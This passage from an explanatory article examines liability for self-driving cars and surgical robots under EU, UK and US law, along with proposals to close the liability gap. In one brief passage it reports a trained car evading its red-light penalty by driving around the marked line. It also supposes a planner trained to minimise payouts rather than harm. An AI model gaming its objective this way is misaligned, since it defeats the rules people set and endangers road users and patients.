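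Courts must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence it is required to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A missing data recorder counts as a breach if the law required one. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the cyclist needs to show only that a defect was likely. A similar presumption can help her show that the defect caused her injury. The company can rebut these presumptions with its own evidence.

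Each country has to write these rules into national law. About two months before the deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had done so, and 13 countries had reported no significant progress, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Germany published its act on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and safety authorities. Ireland still had no published draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

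These delays matter because an individual generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, but a cyclist in a country that is late in writing it into national law may have to wait for its full benefit.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made some negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, including claims against users of the AI. The Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). A patient can therefore use the new presumptions against the maker of a surgical robot, but a claim that the hospital used the robot carelessly still depends on ordinary national law.

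### Britain: immunity for the user, and the insurer pays first

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will protect the person in the driver's seat of an authorised self-driving car from prosecution for how the car drives itself. That person, the "user-in-charge", remains responsible for other duties, such as insuring the car. The immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed. The Act would not protect a driver like the one in Key Largo, whose car needed constant supervision.

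The immunity covers crimes, while the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 governs compensation. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the injured person and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The cyclist would not have to prove a defect or see the reward function. An insurer that had paid 40 similar claims could notice the pattern and hire experts she could not afford.

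But the insurer's claim against the maker would depend on older law. Burton and colleagues say the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably covers software only when it comes in a physical form, which would exclude a flaw that arrived in an online update. Until the law changes, insurers may have to pay for flaws that only the makers can fix. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) says the final report is due in late 2027.

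### When the surgeon only supervises

Britain's insurance rule does not apply to hospitals. A patient injured by a surgical robot has to work out whether to sue the surgeon, the hospital or the maker, and the answer depends on who was making the decisions.

| Who may be liable | Surgeon controls the robot | Robot operates and surgeon supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | For poor technique or judgement | For using the robot on an unsuitable patient, or missing an error that a careful supervisor would have stopped |
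| Hospital | For employees' negligence, and for poor training or maintenance | For the same things, but the robot's own errors are not employees' negligence |
| Maker | For a defective design, a manufacturing fault or poor warnings | For the same things, including flaws in decisions the surgeon used to make |

Suppose a surgical robot clips the wrong duct half a second after it starts to move, too quickly for any surgeon to stop it. If a surgeon employed by the hospital had carelessly made the same mistake, the hospital would be liable. But a robot is not a legal person and can't be negligent, so the patient has to prove that the hospital was careless in some other way or that the robot was defective. Burton and colleagues call this the liability gap. They find a smaller gap with programs that only advise, because a doctor who reasonably relies on bad advice is not negligent.

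US law can widen the liability gap. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims about the safety of devices with premarket approval (PMA). Patients can bring more claims over devices cleared through the 510(k) path. A surgical robot that is made more autonomous may need a PMA instead of 510(k) clearance, so its maker could gain protection from lawsuits just as the robot takes over the surgeon's decisions. A PMA requires stronger evidence, but that evidence may not cover the robot's objective.

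### Proposals to close the gap

Burton and colleagues propose a law that treats an autonomous system as an employee solely to make its user liable. If a surgical robot did something that would be negligent for a surgeon to do, the hospital would pay. They want the law to be neutral about technology, so that a hospital can't reduce its liability by replacing a person with an equally risky machine. A hospital can't easily inspect a robot's objective, but it can refuse to buy the robot unless the maker agrees to cover such claims.

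The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue more broadly in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that, because AI programs have no intentions, the law should judge them by objective standards of conduct and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. In the cyclist's case, a court would ask whether a reasonable driver would have pulled out. As with a US recall, the kind of fault behind the decision would not matter.

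Judging a machine by a human standard of care works well for a crash when a court can compare the car's driving with a careful human's. It works less well for a sepsis program that slightly raises the death rate, because each recommendation may look reasonable on its own. A human standard may also be too lenient for a machine that can react faster than any person.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when breaking it would benefit their users. Such a design would apply before anyone is hurt, and it would have ruled out Tesla's rolling stops. But someone has to turn each law into something the machine can measure, and the machine may find a way around that measure. The car trained at the University of Tartu sometimes avoided its red-light penalty by driving around the line that marked the light.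 Obeying the law also does little to prevent legal harms, such as a badly chosen drug dose.

A stricter form of strict liability would make the operator pay for every injury its machine caused, even if no one could prove a defect. Suppose a flaw costs $1.5 million to remove and will injure five people over a fleet's lifetime, with damages of $400,000 each. An operator that must compensate all five will pay $2 million, so it saves money by removing the flaw. If it must compensate only victims who can prove a defect, and one in four can, it expects to pay $500,000 and saves money by leaving the flaw in place.

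However, liability payments are only a proxy for harm, and a company could train its planner to minimise payouts instead of harm. Because compensation often depends on lost earnings, such a planner would take more risks near a pensioner than near a banker.

Compulsory insurance ensures that money is available if the operator goes bankrupt, and premiums can rise long before a court reaches a verdict. But insurers will find it hard to price the risk of a new system. One bad update could also cause claims across a whole fleet in the same week, so insurers would need larger reserves or a government guarantee for extreme losses.

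A compensation fund could pay victims when nobody is liable or the liable company no longer exists. The European Union lets member countries use such schemes but prefers that they not use public money. At a hearing described in Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), Germany's main consumer association suggested creating a fund like the one that protects package-holiday customers, if future cases show a need for it. A fund pays quickly, but if it charged every manufacturer the same fee, one whose products injured ten people would pay no more than one whose products injured a single person. Basing the fee on each manufacturer's injury record would keep some of the pressure to fix flaws.

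Strict liability for the operator, with the insurer paying first, seems to fit robotaxis best, because they already need insurance and their operators can pay. Burton and colleagues' proposal seems better for surgery, where many patients have complications even when nobody makes a mistake. A hospital that had to pay for every bad outcome might avoid treating the sickest patients.

### Does liability come too late or deter useful systems?

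Lawsuits are slow. The jury in *Benavides* reached its verdict more than six years after the crash, and a faulty objective could have spread through several generations of software in that time. But the prospect of paying damages can lead a company to check its objective before release. Lawsuits can also uncover evidence that regulators never asked for, including a maker's records of how people misused its product.

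The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that liability will keep useful systems off the market. It says that no car in 2019 could have prevented the Key Largo crash, that juries judge old designs with hindsight, and that braking for hazards outside the lane might have caused other collisions. In its view, Tesla might have faced less liability if it had offered no driver assistance.

This complaint has a real economic basis. If a feature prevents 100 crashes and causes 10, the public is better off, but the company may have to pay for the 10 and isn't paid for preventing the 100. Large punitive damages make this imbalance worse and are hard to predict.

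An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). This argument is more convincing when the maker could have avoided the harm cheaply. Cadillac's system suggests that Tesla could have kept driver assistance but restricted where people used it. The company in the cyclist's case could have kept its car on the road but trained it with a higher collision penalty.
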